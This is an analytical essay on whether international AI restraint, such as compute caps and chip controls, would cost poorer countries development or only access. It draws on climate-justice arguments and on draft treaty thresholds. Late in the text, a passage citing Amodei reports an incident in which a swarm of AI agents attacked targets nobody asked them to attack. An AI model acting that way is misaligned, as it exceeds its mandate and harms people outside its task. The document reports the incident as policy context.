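# Whether AI restraint costs poorer countries development or only access

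## The question and the coal comparison

AI restraint means slowing, capping, pausing or banning the development of more capable general AI, whether by agreement or imposition. General AI systems can do a wide range of mental work, unlike narrow AI built for one task. Advocates of restraint mostly want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would also have drawbacks, which would affect some countries more than others. Poorer countries here are those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. They are home to 6.8 billion people, according to its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), and only a few of these countries train the kind of systems that a slowdown would affect. The question is whether restraint would hold back their development, as a limit on fossil fuels might, or only reduce their access to a technology that others make.

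The dispute sharpened in the second half of 2026. In September Dario Amodei (2026), head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Poorer countries, meanwhile, were asking for more AI and more say over it. Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that delegates in Shanghai had warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reported that developing nations had called for a greater role in writing the rules.

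### The comparison with coal

Climate negotiators have a principle for disputes of this kind, common but differentiated responsibilities, which requires all states to act but richer states to do more and sooner. Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, proposed reviving the principle for AI's carbon footprint, not for limits on AI itself. Applying it to AI restraint is a further step, which a sceptic can resist by arguing that limits on AI and limits on emissions deprive countries of different things.

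Almost any country can mine or buy coal, build a power station of a very old design, and run factories on the electricity, so a limit on coal stops it from doing something it could otherwise do. Very few countries could train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models at a given time, even if there were no limit on training. On this view, a poorer country that asks for room to develop frontier AI, as it once asked for room to emit, is asking for permission to do something it doesn't have the means to do.

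The sceptic can add that an exemption can protect a country's coal industry but does almost nothing for a country whose AI comes from abroad. The electricity from a tonne of coal goes to the people connected to the power station, so a cut in Germany leaves an Indian plant running as before. A trained model, by contrast, can serve users anywhere. If a treaty capped training in the United States and China but exempted Kenya, Kenya would keep the right to train models but be unable to use it, and would still go without the models that American and Chinese companies would have made.

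That is the comparison at its strongest. It is a claim to test, and it has at least two weak points.

The World Bank finds that the leading AI companies are concentrated in the United States and China, and it counts China as a developing country in its trade figures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers it likely that all the states able to house frontier development would sign an agreement. If so, the signatories would include at least one country that the Bank counts as developing and that is fully able to build frontier AI.

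The other is time, because "could not do anyway" describes a country at a given date, while a limit may last for decades. Having coal did not give a country steam engines, and the World Bank estimates that lower-income countries adopted the engine widely only about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. Halfway through that lag, an observer could have made the sceptic's argument that a limit on steam would deprive most countries of nothing they were able to do. The objection has less force against a five-year pause than against a permanent ban, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals do envisage an end to the limits, because broad limits forgo benefits.

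### Training a model and running one

A general AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model often has many billions of them. In the main stage of training a language model, developers start with random weights and pass text through the model. They compare its prediction of the next fragment of text with the actual one, then shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

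Developing frontier AI requires tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to house, power and cool them, very large data sets, and expert researchers, who are scarce worldwide. The World Bank cites an estimate of more than $7 billion for the hardware alone in Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in the United States, as of June 2025, and says that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has been rising by a factor of 1.9 a year. It projects that five American technology companies will have about $775 billion in capital spending in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

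Running a finished model is called inference. The model takes a new input, such as a question or a medical scan, and produces an output. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a "pause button" on AI, notes that engineers typically measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. It treats the total used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do, which is why so many proposals seek to limit that total.

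A common rule of thumb shows how far apart the two activities lie. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and running the model takes roughly two per weight for every token it processes. For an illustrative model with 70 billion weights, the rule gives these totals:

| Activity | Approximate compute |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
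| Further training on 100 million tokens of local text | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Producing an answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |

The original training run uses as much computation as producing about 45 billion answers. Fine-tuning, or further training, on local material takes about 1/150,000 as much as the original run. These figures somewhat understate what using or adapting a model takes, because they leave out the labour of collecting local data and because recent models often work through many thousands of tokens before they answer. Even so, the gap is so wide that a country can be nowhere near able to train such a model and still be quite able to use or modify one.

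Prices have also fallen. The World Bank reports that the price of processing a million tokens with a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first public version of ChatGPT, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. The leading companies have already paid to train their models, and one more user adds little to their costs.

A user can reach a model in two main ways. The developer may keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet, in which case it can raise the price, change the model or cut off a country. Or the developer may publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples of these open-weight models. People keep the copies they have downloaded even if the developer later changes its policy, but they still need their own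 or rented chips to run them, and the copies do not improve on their own.

### Forms of restraint

The most common design is a cap on training compute. Under the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would prohibit training runs above a set threshold, restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, track AI chips and verify one another's compliance. They would need to monitor the running of models only if somebody had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, and would then have to monitor even small computing clusters that could run them.

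*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews tiered proposals that would allow training above a certain compute threshold only inside a joint international laboratory. One proposal sets that threshold at 10²³ FLOP and another at 10²⁴, and some would also ban all training above a higher threshold. The illustrative model in the table exceeds both of the lower figures, so thresholds at that level would cover much more than the 2026 frontier. Even a poorer country with modest ambitions for a national model therefore has reason to care about the exact number.

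Other proposals would prevent a particular outcome or limit the speed of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty language to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a much milder proposal. He rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, and argues for legal speed limits that would not halt training. A country that would lose a great deal under a ban might lose a year or two of improvement under a speed limit.

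### Adopting, adapting and building

Poorer countries can gain from AI in three ways, which the World Bank calls adopting, adapting and advancing. Adopting means using a finished tool, as when a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for help with an advertisement. Adapting means fitting an existing model to local needs, for instance by training it further on a local language or connecting it to a ministry's documents. Advancing, or building, means training frontier models and owning the infrastructure behind them. Each requires more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before.

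The Bank does not regard building as a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar view because high public debt leaves governments little room for costly AI industrial policy, while adoption remains within reach. But adoption alone often disappoints. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. The Bank therefore expects the largest benefits to come from adaptation, citing SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and Latin America's Latam-GPT.

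The scheme's categories are not sharply separated. The Bank lists India's Sarvam AI and InkubaLM, a model for five African languages, as examples of advancing because their developers trained models from scratch. But they did so to serve local languages better, which is different from competing with OpenAI. A cap set at the frontier would not affect such projects, but a low cap might.

Two kinds of loss follow from the scheme. A country suffers *loss of production* when it is not allowed to build its own AI industry. It suffers *loss of access* when it cannot use AI systems built elsewhere, or when better ones never come to exist. For example, a clinic may have to give up a diagnostic tool that its nurses use every day, or it may keep that tool but never receive a better one. Limits on running models, or a supplier's decision to cut off the country, could take away the existing tool. A cap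 on training could prevent the better one from being developed.

Of the three routes, adapting is the one that involves both production and access. A team in Jakarta that fine-tunes a foreign open-weight model is a user, because it depends on weights it could not have produced, and also a producer, because it employs engineers, gathers data and may sell the result. A cap on frontier training would probably leave the team's own work legal, at least if the treaty counts only the operations used for fine-tuning and not those used to train the base model. But the cap would remove the next generation of base models, so the team would lose an input and, with it, some of the product it hoped to sell. The nearest counterpart in the age of coal is a mill that buys its electricity from another country.

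It is hard to say how badly such a team would suffer. Open models' share of newly released notable models was already falling without any treaty, from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank. The Bank also warns that adapters may be left with outdated models, especially in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep improving. But a restraint that bound everyone would hold back the attackers' models too, so an ageing model would lose less of its value in these fields than it does in an unrestrained race.

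AI production also includes the products used to build AI systems. The Bank finds that about half of the world's exports of these products come from developing countries, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips before one of its companies launched a locally designed AI chip in 2025. If a cap on training reduced orders for data-centre equipment, these countries could lose factory work even if they had never planned to train a frontier model. But the cap might reduce orders only a little, because running models requires much of the same equipment.

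### What the evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence can settle whether the loss is one of production or of access. Treaty texts are the best evidence of what restraint would forbid and to whom the ban would apply, but the current texts are proposals, and governments would rewrite them. Counts of chips, data centres, models and researchers can show who is able to build now. They don't show how that will change, so the objection about time needs other evidence.

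Economic history offers evidence on whether countries grew rich by making a new technology or by using it well. The World Bank argues that the countries that benefited most from earlier general-purpose technologies were not always the ones that invented them. Extending this argument to AI assumes that AI will follow steam and electricity in this respect, which cannot be confirmed from history.

Trials and usage records measure what people in poorer countries gain from the AI they already have. This evidence is sparse in some areas. According to the World Bank, only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. No trial can test an AI model that restraint would prevent from existing. Only economic models can estimate the loss from slower progress, and they don't test their assumptions about the speed and spread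 of AI.

Official statements are good evidence of what governments demand and which loss they complain of. They are weaker evidence of harm, because a government may ask for a national model for reasons of prestige or security that have little to do with income. Moral and legal arguments can establish whether a country has a claim to something it could not have made for itself, and against whom, but the size of the loss has to be estimated from the other sources.

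## Moral and legal argument: the right to development in climate talks

Climate negotiators accept that poorer countries may increase their emissions for a time while richer countries cut theirs. The case for this rests on several premises from different sources. Anyone arguing for similar treatment of poorer countries under AI restraint needs most of these premises to hold for AI too.

1. Under the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986), all peoples have a right to take part in development and enjoy it, and states must cooperate to remove obstacles to it.
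2. In the Framework Convention on Climate Change, which states concluded at the United Nations (1992), they accepted a common duty to protect the climate, agreed that richer states should lead, and recognised that developing countries would need more energy.
3. Agarwal and Narain (1991), in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, argued that the planet can absorb only so much greenhouse gas, that every person has an equal claim to this capacity, and that rich countries take far more than their share.
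4. Shue (1993), in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions*, argued that emissions people need for a decent life have priority over emissions that merely add to comfort.
5. Paul Baer and three colleagues, in the Greenhouse Development Rights framework (2008), assigned the cost of climate action to people above an income threshold, according to their means and their past emissions.

If these premises all hold, poorer countries may emit more for a while, and richer countries must cut first and pay most of the cost. The argument also depends on a further premise, that a country with room to emit can use it. Supporters seldom state this premise because it is so plainly true of coal.

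### What states have agreed

Article 1 of the Declaration gives all peoples a right to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development. A country that only consumed what others made would enjoy development without contributing much to it. A country could therefore cite Article 1 whether it complains of losing production or of losing access. Article 1 also affirms peoples' sovereignty over their natural wealth, and Article 4 calls on states to help provide developing countries with the means to develop.

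The Declaration does not bind states, and governments and scholars still dispute what the right to development contains. Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development* records that 146 states voted for the Declaration, the United States voted against and eight others abstained. Later instruments, including the Rio Declaration of 1992, repeated the right, so a government that invokes it is appealing to something most states have endorsed several times without agreeing on what they owe one another.

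Article 7 of the Declaration on the Right to Development asks states to pursue complete disarmament under international control and to spend the resources they save on development, particularly in developing countries. The states that voted for the declaration evidently saw no conflict between the right to development and giving up dangerous technology. If AI restraint is more like arms control than like a cap on emissions, Article 7 is a closer precedent than anything in the climate treaties.

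The United Nations climate convention is binding. In its preamble, the parties noted that most past and current emissions came from developed countries and that emissions per head in developing countries were still low. They also accepted that developing countries' energy consumption would need to grow. This protects future use as well as present use, which matters for the objection about time, because a country did not need to have built its power stations by 1992 to benefit. Article 3 commits developed countries to take the lead, on the basis of common but differentiated responsibilities, and recognises a right to promote sustainable development.

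*Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) compares five plausible principles for dividing the burden of mitigation and argues that the convention's norms rule out all but two, both of which require very deep cuts in carbon dioxide emissions.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an authoritative but non-binding advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the Court used the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities as a guide to interpreting the law. The American Society of International Law adds that parties to the Paris Agreement must take measures with due diligence and in line with that principle. Differentiation therefore affects how much diligence a state owes, but it does not excuse a poorer state from acting.

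The Court also placed states on a spectrum. Judge Xue objected that this distorted the climate treaties' structure, according to a University of Auckland commentary, which names China as the obvious case of a country whose contribution and capacity are both growing. A spectrum would matter even more for AI, because China can build frontier models. It would sit close to the United States on a spectrum, whereas under a two-group scheme it could claim the lighter duties of a developing country.

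None of this automatically applies to AI. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court says its task is to identify existing law, and it refuses to anticipate law that legislators have not yet made. States that want differentiated duties in an AI agreement will have to write them in.

### Sharing the atmosphere

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that any limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions over all time. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, calls this limit a single budget for all nations and generations, in which each tonne one person emits becomes unavailable to everyone else. Climate negotiators argue about shares for this reason.

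Agarwal and Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, were criticizing a report by the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, which had ranked India fifth among the world's emitters. WRI had calculated each country's share of the gases emitted and assigned it the same share of the gases that stayed in the atmosphere. But oceans, vegetation and other natural sinks were absorbing about 17,500 million of the 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emitted each year. Agarwal and Narain pointed out that WRI's method in effect divided this absorption among countries in proportion to their emissions. It credited the United States with 2,519 million tonnes and India with 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people.

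They divided the sinks by population instead, and held a country responsible only for what it emitted above its share. India had 16.2 percent of the world's people but emitted carbon dioxide equivalent to only 6 percent of what the sinks absorbed. The United States had 4.7 percent of the people and emitted the equivalent of 26 percent. By this accounting, India had added nothing to the build-up of carbon dioxide. Countries could also trade their unused shares to countries that exceeded theirs, so a share was worth something even to a country that could not yet use it.

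The carbon budget can be divided in the same way. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. For 2 °C the figure was 1,055 billion tonnes. Split equally among 8.3 billion people, the 1.5 °C budget is about 20 tonnes per person and the 2 °C budget about 127 tonnes. The table shows how long these shares would last at recent emissions from fossil fuels, with population held constant.

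| Country | Yearly emissions per head | Equal share for 1.5 °C lasts | Equal share for 2 °C lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 14 tonnes | 1.5 years | 9 years |
| India | about 2.2 tonnes | 9 years | 58 years |
| Kenya | about 0.4 tonnes | 51 years | about 320 years |

At current emission rates, an average American would use up an equal share of the smaller budget by the middle of 2027, while an average Kenyan's share would last half a century, or a decade at five times the current rate. The calculation favors the United States because it ignores everything emitted before 2026.

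### Need and the ability to pay

Shue distinguishes subsistence emissions from luxury emissions, so that a tonne from a family's cooking fire counts for more than a tonne from a pleasure trip, whereas equal shares treat every tonne alike. Agarwal and Narain had made a similar complaint about WRI, which added the methane from subsistence farmers' rice fields to the exhaust of cars in rich countries. Shue was arguing against economists' advice to cut emissions wherever it was cheapest. The cheapest cuts might well be among the poor, and Hickey (2023) quotes Shue's reply that it is unfair to ask some people to "surrender necessities" so that others can keep their luxuries.

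Shue (1994), in *After You*, described what the rich were asking of the poor as a unique sacrifice, because no people had ever chosen to live far below a level that others had reached and below what they could sustain, at least for a time, "with their own resources". The condition about a people's own resources is easy to overlook for coal, but it is the hardest one to meet for AI.

Ability to pay is a separate ground, which does not depend on anyone having done wrong. *Global environment and international inequality* (Shue, 1999) explains it with three parties who have incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 and must each give up a third for a common project. The equal rate is unfair because it leaves the first two with $6,000 and $2,000 but the third with $600, in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750.

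The Greenhouse Development Rights framework turned these ideas into a formula. Its threshold is an income of about $7,500 a year at purchasing power parity, or roughly $20 a day, which is somewhat above a global poverty line. A country's *capacity* is the sum of all its residents' income above the threshold. Its *responsibility* is its cumulative emissions since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. Its share of the global bill is then

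share = ½ × (national capacity ÷ world capacity) + ½ × (national responsibility ÷ world responsibility)

The formula uses individual incomes rather than national averages. Suppose a country has ten people, of whom eight earn $2,000 and two earn $17,500. The average is $5,100, well below the threshold, but the two richer residents each earn $10,000 above it, so the country has a capacity of $20,000. If all ten earned $5,100, it would have none. The framework therefore exempts poor people wherever they live, but still counts what rich people in poor countries earn above the threshold.

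### Objections to the climate argument

The American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach made one of the best-known attacks on this argument in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They accept that rich countries should help poor ones but would keep that help out of a climate treaty. In their view, a treaty must leave every state better off by its own judgment, or the states that lose will not sign. They also consider equal per-head shares of emissions rights a clumsy form of aid, because the money would be allocated by population rather than poverty, and governments would not have to pass it on to the poor. They reject blame for past emissions because many of the emitters are dead and did not know they were doing harm.

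Shue had already answered the point about blame, arguing that it is quite usual to hold people responsible for repairing damage they could not foresee, even though it would be unfair to punish them for it. People in rich countries also benefit from their ancestors' emissions. A child born in Belgium in 1975 had better medical care, schooling and prospects than a child born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Rich countries also went on emitting after they knew the danger, so the Greenhouse Development Rights framework can start its count in 1990 and still assign them a large share.

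The charge of clumsiness is stronger, but it applies much less to a formula based on individual incomes than to equal shares. On feasibility, Shue replies that states do not willingly cooperate with others they can see treating them unfairly, so a treaty that ignores fairness may fail too. Neither side can prove its prediction. What states will sign also does not determine what they owe, a question Posner and Weisbach leave more open than the tone of their book suggests.

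Some philosophers who care about the poor doubt that emissions are the right thing to share. In *Just Emissions*, Caney argues that none of the usual defences of equal per-head emission rights succeeds. A Carnegie Council article (2007) warns against turning a claim to subsistence into a human right to pollute. People need light, heat, food and transport, and they need emissions only while they have no other way to get these. Shue later returned to the subject in *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition*, where he acknowledges that non-carbon energy can now be as affordable as fossil fuel but thinks the distinction between subsistence and luxury still matters.

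A more political objection is that the right to development serves as cover for fossil-fuel interests. In *Reconciling the Global South's Right to Develop with Leaving Fossil Fuels Underground*, Heras, Rammelt and Gupta (2025) examined such interests in 127 low- and middle-income countries. They found that governments, companies and investors use the right to justify new extraction as fair or as a way to relieve poverty. The seven rationales they identify range from a "global power right", which they ascribe to China, to a "pure right to development" for Angola, Mozambique and Bangladesh. They argue that more extraction would bring many of these countries debt and stranded assets instead of development.

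That is good evidence that people misuse the right, but it does not refute the right itself. Heras and colleagues themselves propose reading it as a right to *sustainable* development, which would support leaving fuels in the ground in return for finance and technology. Their finding suggests that when a company or ministry opposes AI restraint on behalf of the poor, one should ask whether the poor would receive what it wants to protect.

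### Is there a shared AI budget?

Shue sorts supplies into four kinds. People can increase some, such as money, simply by deciding to, and others, such as paper, through investment and effort. Some natural supplies, such as sunlight, are practically unlimited, while others, such as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, are limited. When the total is fixed, how to divide it becomes a pressing moral question, because a larger share for one person leaves less for others.

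Unlike coal, a trained model does not itself need to be rationed. Burning a tonne of coal destroys it and uses up part of the carbon budget, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so someone in Nairobi can download the model without taking anything away from a user in Lima.

A chip that is running the model for one person, however, has less time for the next. If everyone on Earth asked the illustrative model with 70 billion weights for ten answers of 1,000 tokens a day, that would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations daily, nearly twice as many as the model's whole training run took. With chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the world would need some 340,000 of them running constantly. If the model processed a hundred times as many tokens for each answer, it would need 34 million. While chips are scarce, users who can pay more get served first. But manufacturers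 can make more chips, so in Shue's scheme they belong with paper rather than the atmosphere.

No natural limit sets a fixed budget for training compute, but a treaty could, depending on its design. With a cap on each training run, a run in France would not reduce what Ghana could train, so there would be no shares to argue about. A cap on the world's total training compute would create a fixed budget, which someone would then have to divide among countries.

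Equal shares by population would work badly for training compute. If the world limited training to 10²⁶ FLOP a year, Kenya's share would be about 7 × 10²³, roughly a ninth of what the illustrative model takes. A small amount of coal is still useful, but a ninth of the training compute does not produce a model that is a ninth as useful. Kenya could do better by pooling its quota with its neighbours, since Africa as a whole would have enough for about three such models. It could also trade its quota, as Agarwal and Narain proposed for emissions, and an American developer might offer cheap access in exchange. A formal right to train could therefore be worth having even for a country that cannot train models, but only if the treaty sets a world total and lets countries trade.

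The danger from AI is also harder to divide into shares than the danger from emissions. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, so a safe total can be split into safe shares. People who fear a catastrophe from AI mostly fear the single most capable system. If one such system could cause a catastrophe, no country could safely be allowed to build one. An exemption for poorer countries would then defeat the purpose of the limit if it covered those able to build such a system, and would be safe but nearly worthless for the rest.

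### What past training has used up

Rich countries' past emissions left other countries less room to emit. Poorer countries can make the same complaint about past AI training only if it used up something they were owed.

Electricity use is one candidate for such a debt. Training the illustrative model would take about 4.4 million chip-hours. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, and 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the training would emit about 1,750 tonnes, as much as 125 Americans emit in a year. Frontier training runs emit far more, but this debt falls within the carbon budget, and climate policy can deal with it without a special rule for AI.

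Data offers a better parallel with the climate argument. The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, applies the right to development directly to AI. It argues that a few powerful companies have gathered cultural heritage and traditional knowledge in ways that risk repeating colonial extraction, and it calls for fair compensation for data. Training on a song or a folk tale doesn't use it up, but taking it without consent or payment can still wrong the community it came from. The complaint is plausible and supports a claim to payment, but not a claim to room for training. It would be just as strong if nobody restrained AI.

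Another possible argument is that the pioneers used up the margin of safety by training without limits and publishing methods that let later teams reach the same capability with less computation. Regulators may then have to set a lower threshold, so that latecomers face a tighter limit than the pioneers did. But latecomers can use the better methods too, and can get as much capability under the lower threshold as the pioneers once got under a higher one. The argument is stronger if a treaty lets companies keep and sell models that they trained above the new limit, because the pioneers would then hold an advantage that the law forbids anyone else to acquire.

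Shue answered the claim that poor countries had also gained from industrialisation by arguing that they had mostly paid for what they received. This is only partly true of AI. Companies charge for many services, but they also give away open-weight models, which a university in Dhaka can download without paying the developer. The complaint also has little support in law. The International Court of Justice took the General Assembly's question about "legal consequences" to concern breaches of obligations, not lawful acts that caused damage. Companies that trained earlier frontier models generally breached no international limit on training.

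### Need, payment and a country's own resources

People in poorer countries need medical care and schooling as urgently as they need energy, but it is unclear whether they need frontier AI to get that care and schooling. The South Centre points to small AI tools that support maternal care on remote Pacific islands and screen for tuberculosis in India, often without a broadband connection. A cap on frontier training would not affect these tools. An argument from need is therefore a strong reason to protect existing uses and to oppose any restraint that would switch them off. It is a reason to protect the next frontier model only if that model would meet vital needs that present models, narrow AI or more nurses could not meet at a bearable cost. Judging whether it would requires evidence about what AI does in clinics and classrooms.

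Need can also count in favour of restraint. Shue holds that a state must take account of harm it causes abroad when four conditions are met: its policies contribute substantially to the harm, the victims' own states cannot block it, the harm is to a vital interest such as bodily safety, and some alternative policy would harm no vital interest. If frontier AI carries the risks that advocates of restraint describe, a small country cannot block them, just as a low-lying island cannot stop the seas from rising. The fourth condition is the doubtful one, because people may die if slowing AI delays a cure. Still, one could reasonably see people in poorer countries as endangered by others' AI development as well as held back by others' restraint.

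Ability to pay is the easiest climate principle to apply to AI restraint. Restraint would cost money for inspection and perhaps for compensation, and the reasons for not taking that money from people near subsistence apply to AI as well as to coal. The Greenhouse Development Rights formula could keep its capacity half, but the responsibility half would need a new measure, most obviously cumulative training compute. Most poorer countries would score close to zero on that measure.

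The argument also assumes that a country can use the room it asks for. Shue's unique sacrifice was to forgo what one's own resources could sustain, and both the Declaration and the climate convention affirm sovereignty over those resources. A country with its own coal fits that description. If a country gets its AI from California, a cap on frontier training deprives it of something that other people's resources would have produced, so the description does not apply. The convention's concern for future growth preserves the claim for countries with a realistic prospect of training frontier models while the limit lasts. A threshold low enough to cover national-language models would extend the claim to many more countries.

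The premises about basic need and ability to pay hold for AI much as they do for energy, although whether need extends to better frontier models is an empirical question. The premises about a finite budget and its past overuse fail unless states choose to cap the world's total training or let the pioneers keep what is forbidden to others. The premise about a country's own resources holds for China but, at present, fails for most poorer countries. For the rest, it depends on how low the limit is and how long it lasts. Most poorer countries therefore have a weak case for exemption from a cap at the frontier and a stronger one for asking richer countries to bear its cost.

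## Treaty and policy texts: what AI restraint would forbid

What a poorer country would lose under AI restraint depends on where the limit is set, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on this. The strictest detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. It has draft treaty articles with commentary, and MIRI's researchers describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study. The milder texts, which come from inside the AI companies, do not cap training compute, and one of them would not forbid anything.

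### The draft agreement's limits on training

Under the draft, states would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and inspectors could monitor the run. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train without telling the authorities. The same limits would apply in the United States and Ghana, because MIRI's researchers believe that a superintelligent system built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

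The rule of thumb for training compute shows which side of a threshold a model falls on:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a real example, and the other rows of the table are illustrative.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Status under the draft |
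|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Legal without approval |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | Legal with approval |
| 10 billion active parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | Legal with approval |
| DeepSeek-V3: 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal to train anew |
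| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Illegal |

The result for DeepSeek-V3 is close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that MIRI's researchers give. They chose a threshold slightly below the best models of August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

A training run at the ban threshold would cost about $1.7 million in chip rental, assuming that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which puts the run at about 700,000 chip-hours, and rents for $2.50 an hour. On the same assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model in the last row would cost about $11 million. Staff, data and failed experiments could make the totals several times higher, but many middle-income governments could still afford them. The sceptic's argument that restraint would deprive poorer countries only of things they could not do anyway therefore fails at this threshold, though it may hold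 for a cap at the 2026 frontier.

The draft would still allow a modest national model. Training a model with 11 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold. Such a model would have to compete with free models that other developers trained with more compute before the agreement, so its main advantage would probably be how well it handles local languages.

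To get approval, a government would have to report the training run in advance and give the agreement's technical body access to all the training code and, under supervision, all the data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A health ministry could be refused permission solely because it would not show its patient records to foreign officials.

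The technical body could authorise exceptions, even above the ban threshold, for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A group of poorer countries negotiating over this text might gain more from adding national-language models, which are not on the list, than from asking for a general exemption.

### Adapting existing models

The draft sets a separate limit for adapting existing models. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Post-training above 10²² FLOP requires approval, as other runs do.

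A team in Jakarta that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of Indonesian text would use about 1/240 of the compute that requires approval. The training would take about 45 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at the efficiency MIRI's researchers assume in their examples. The team would need approval beyond 24 billion tokens and would break the law beyond about 240 billion. For a 400-billion-parameter model, these limits are about 4 billion and 42 billion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore needs no approval under the draft, but a large project to teach a big model many new languages might need approval or be prohibited.

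Existing models would otherwise stay in use. MIRI's researchers estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, and the researchers do not think it feasible to stop people from running them. Companies could also keep selling their existing services. A nurse or shopkeeper in a poorer country would probably notice no change on the day such an agreement took effect.

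This leniency would have to end if developers trained a system that was catastrophically dangerous just to run, or that could automate much of AI development. MIRI's researchers did not think the models of August 2025 had obviously reached that point.

The judgement looks less secure a year later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The longer states take to agree on a limit, the more likely it is to restrict tools that people already use. A poorer country that expects a cap eventually and mostly wants to keep its access might therefore prefer an early cap.

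### Chips and research

The rules on hardware would affect more people than the ban on large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require any linked group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a facility that the government had declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one university building would exceed the limit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities, though the owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

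The draft would let any country that joined, not only the great powers, host a supervised data centre. But the operator would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not confirm that nobody was using them for illegal training. A country with a hundred data centres could move its work to another site, while a country with only one would have to rent capacity abroad or go without. Its hospitals could lose a service even though they had never trained a model.

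The draft would let member states buy AI chips with a presumption of approval. This presumption would not cover the machines that make chips, because a country might build up an industry and then leave the agreement. Each transfer of these machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Officials would also monitor or prohibit research into better chip fabrication and more efficient AI chips.

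These provisions could stop Malaysia, for example, from moving further up the supply chain. Under the draft, the engineers behind its locally designed AI chip could lose the right to design a better one. This would be a loss of production for a country that already has the industry.

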